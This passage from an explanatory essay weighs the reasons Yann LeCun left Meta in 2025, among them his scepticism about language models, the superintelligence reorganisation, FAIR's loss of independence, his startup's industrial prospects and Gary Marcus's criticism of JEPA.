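LeCun's doubts about language models cannot by themselves explain why he left in 2025, because he had held them for years while working at Meta. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Meta spent most of the next three years trying to catch up. Semafor dates LeCun's argument to the beginning of the ChatGPT era, and in 2024 he was telling interviewers that language models could not really reason. In early 2025 he said on a podcast, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as Fortune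 recalled.

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, LeCun urged Zuckerberg to match OpenAI's technology, and he never objected to Meta having a language model. As long as Llama was a product and FAIR worked on human-level AI, he could think language models were a dead end and still agree with the company's plans.

In June 2025 Meta gave the name "superintelligence" to an organisation whose most important lab built language models. That suggests Meta believed language models could lead to human-level AI, the opposite of LeCun's view. Semafor called the name "really just marketing" and argued that Meta needed good language models simply because every large technology company now does. If so, Zuckerberg had not necessarily decided that LeCun was wrong, and may not have cared whether he was.

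Quartz pointed out that Meta was filling the new lab largely with researchers who had built text-based systems. Anyone deciding whether to leave OpenAI for Meta could now read Meta's best-known scientist calling that work a dead end. LeCun told Heikkilä he was sure many people at Meta wanted him to stop saying so, and that he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong". The disagreement therefore helps explain his departure when combined with the reorganisation, which made his opinion much more inconvenient for Meta.

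LeCun's phrase "politically difficult" seems to refer to office politics rather than national politics. In the Financial Times interview, it leads straight into his remarks about Zuckerberg and the new recruits, and he does not mention Donald Trump. The Decoder noted in October that LeCun had positioned himself against Trump while Zuckerberg had moved closer to the Trump administration, which could have added to the strain.

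Olson also argued that Meta had a choice. It had earned about $62 billion the year before and held $44.5 billion in cash, so it was one of the few companies that could afford to wait for a breakthrough. She is right that Meta had no financial need to neglect LeCun's research, which cost very little compared with its data centres. In the part of the column carried by the Butler Eagle, she concluded that without LeCun Meta "won't invent whatever comes next after LLMs". That conclusion was premature, because Meta kept working on JEPA after he left and in October 2026 published RoboJEPA, its largest study of such models for robots.

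### Was Meta still a place for open, long-term research?

The best evidence from before LeCun left concerns FAIR's independence. The Information's article links his thoughts of resigning to the extra review that FAIR's papers now had to pass. The review related to one of his three conditions for joining Facebook in 2013, that the lab would make its results public.

LeCun's argument in April relied on the separation between research and products. In August, Wang removed that separation by making FAIR responsible for feeding ideas into TBD Lab's models. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that work on language models was now technological development, not research, and that universities shouldn't do it at all. On that view, a research lab that starts helping to train language models has stopped doing its job.

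He gave this reason on the podcast in December and again at VivaTech the following June. French Tech Journal ended its summary of the VivaTech version with "LeCun was done", though he insisted that he was not bitter.

There are two objections to treating the superintelligence push as the only reason LeCun left. The first is that FAIR had been losing people and computing power for years before June 2025, and LeCun had stayed. But that helps explain why he changed his mind, because he had put up with a smaller lab while he could still believe it would work on what he cared about. The second is that Meta, according to heise, denied preventing anyone from publishing, though the denial doesn't cover the review itself.

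It also helps explain why he started a company instead of joining another one. He told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had gone from very open to very closed, that Anthropic had always been closed, and that American companies generally were becoming less transparent as competition increased. Moving to one of them would have made the problem worse. He told Heikkilä that the best place for fundamental research was now what he called a "neolab", a startup that does such research.

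### Investors and jet engines

Some of LeCun's reasons for leaving would have existed even if Zuckerberg had never created MSL. He told Heikkilä that his research had uses in jet engines and heavy industry, and that these did not interest Meta. A jet engine, a steelworks or a chemical plant can have thousands of sensors. He thinks no existing technique can model such a system as a whole, but that a world model could learn its behavior from the sensor readings and predict, for example, what will happen if an operator opens a valve. Meta sells advertising and has no use for this. His November memo made the same point, so he did not invent this reason afterwards.

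He also saw customers that an American company would struggle to win. He told MIT Technology Review that industry and governments wanted a credible AI company that was neither American nor Chinese. Unsupervised Learning reports that he deliberately put the headquarters in Paris and took no money from Silicon Valley venture capitalists, although American backers such as Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions invested.

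eWeek accordingly attributes his exit to "a divergence in priorities", with world models improving at FAIR while Meta was busy catching up on language models. The timing is plausible. V-JEPA 2, which moved real robot arms, came out in June 2025, and investors had recently shown that they would pay for research without a product. LeCun's own examples were Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Safe Superintelligence, founded by its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. He was not very polite about either. Of Murati's backers he said, "I hope the investors know what they do," and of Sutskever's that they had no idea.

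V-JEPA 2 appeared in the same month that Meta invested in Scale AI and announced MSL. The timing therefore doesn't establish whether LeCun left because his research was ready to move outside Meta or because Meta had lost interest in it.

Money alone doesn't convincingly explain LeCun's departure. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the leak that he had said world models might take about a decade to mature. For a project that long, a company earning $62 billion a year is a better sponsor than a startup with $1 billion in the bank, as long as the company stays interested. But the startup offered him control over the direction of the work and the choice of customers. He needed that control less in April, when he thought FAIR was about to concentrate on AMI anyway. The complaints reported from September were also about publishing and Zhao's appointment, not factories.

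### Had his research produced too little?

A less flattering explanation is that LeCun's programme had given Meta too little to justify its cost. Anonymous commenters often say this, and Marcus makes the scientific part of the argument publicly. He writes that LeCun had worked on JEPA at Meta for several years, apparently with a large team by academic standards, and had "not a whole lot to show for it" beyond a few papers that Marcus did not find important.

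Marcus knows the field well, but he judges JEPA by the standards of a competing approach he favours, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules. He thinks a world model has to contain knowledge that a program can look up directly, such as which objects are in a room, where they are and what causes what. If someone tips a tray with a cup on it, Marcus wants the system to have a record that the cup is on the tray and a rule that unsupported things fall, so that it can work out the result and show its reasoning. A JEPA holds a long list of numbers that nobody can read in this way, and he calls it "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network". He would probably make the same objection even if a JEPA predicted correctly what would happen to the cup.

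In the MIT Technology Review interview, LeCun answered that FAIR had been better at producing research than Meta was at using it. That is reasonable for the lab as a whole, since other people did use its software and image models. It is a weaker explanation for JEPA, because the best robot results in 2025 still involved picking up cups and boxes, and even a willing product team at Meta could not have done much with those results.

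So Marcus has a point about the results, but he blames Zuckerberg and Wang for LeCun's departure. Meta is unlikely to have been trying to get rid of unproductive research, since it agreed to work with LeCun's company and went on to train JEPA models with 8 billion weights without him. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, hoped in April 2025 that FAIR would disappear, but he had not worked at Meta since 2022 and was objecting to corporate research labs in general.

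The lack of products may still have hurt LeCun indirectly. If FAIR's world models had already been running in Meta's glasses when Wang decided the lab's purpose in August, it would have been much harder to turn FAIR into a supplier for TBD Lab. LeCun could offer only promising experiments and a forecast of about ten years, and Meta's last language model had embarrassed the company four months earlier.
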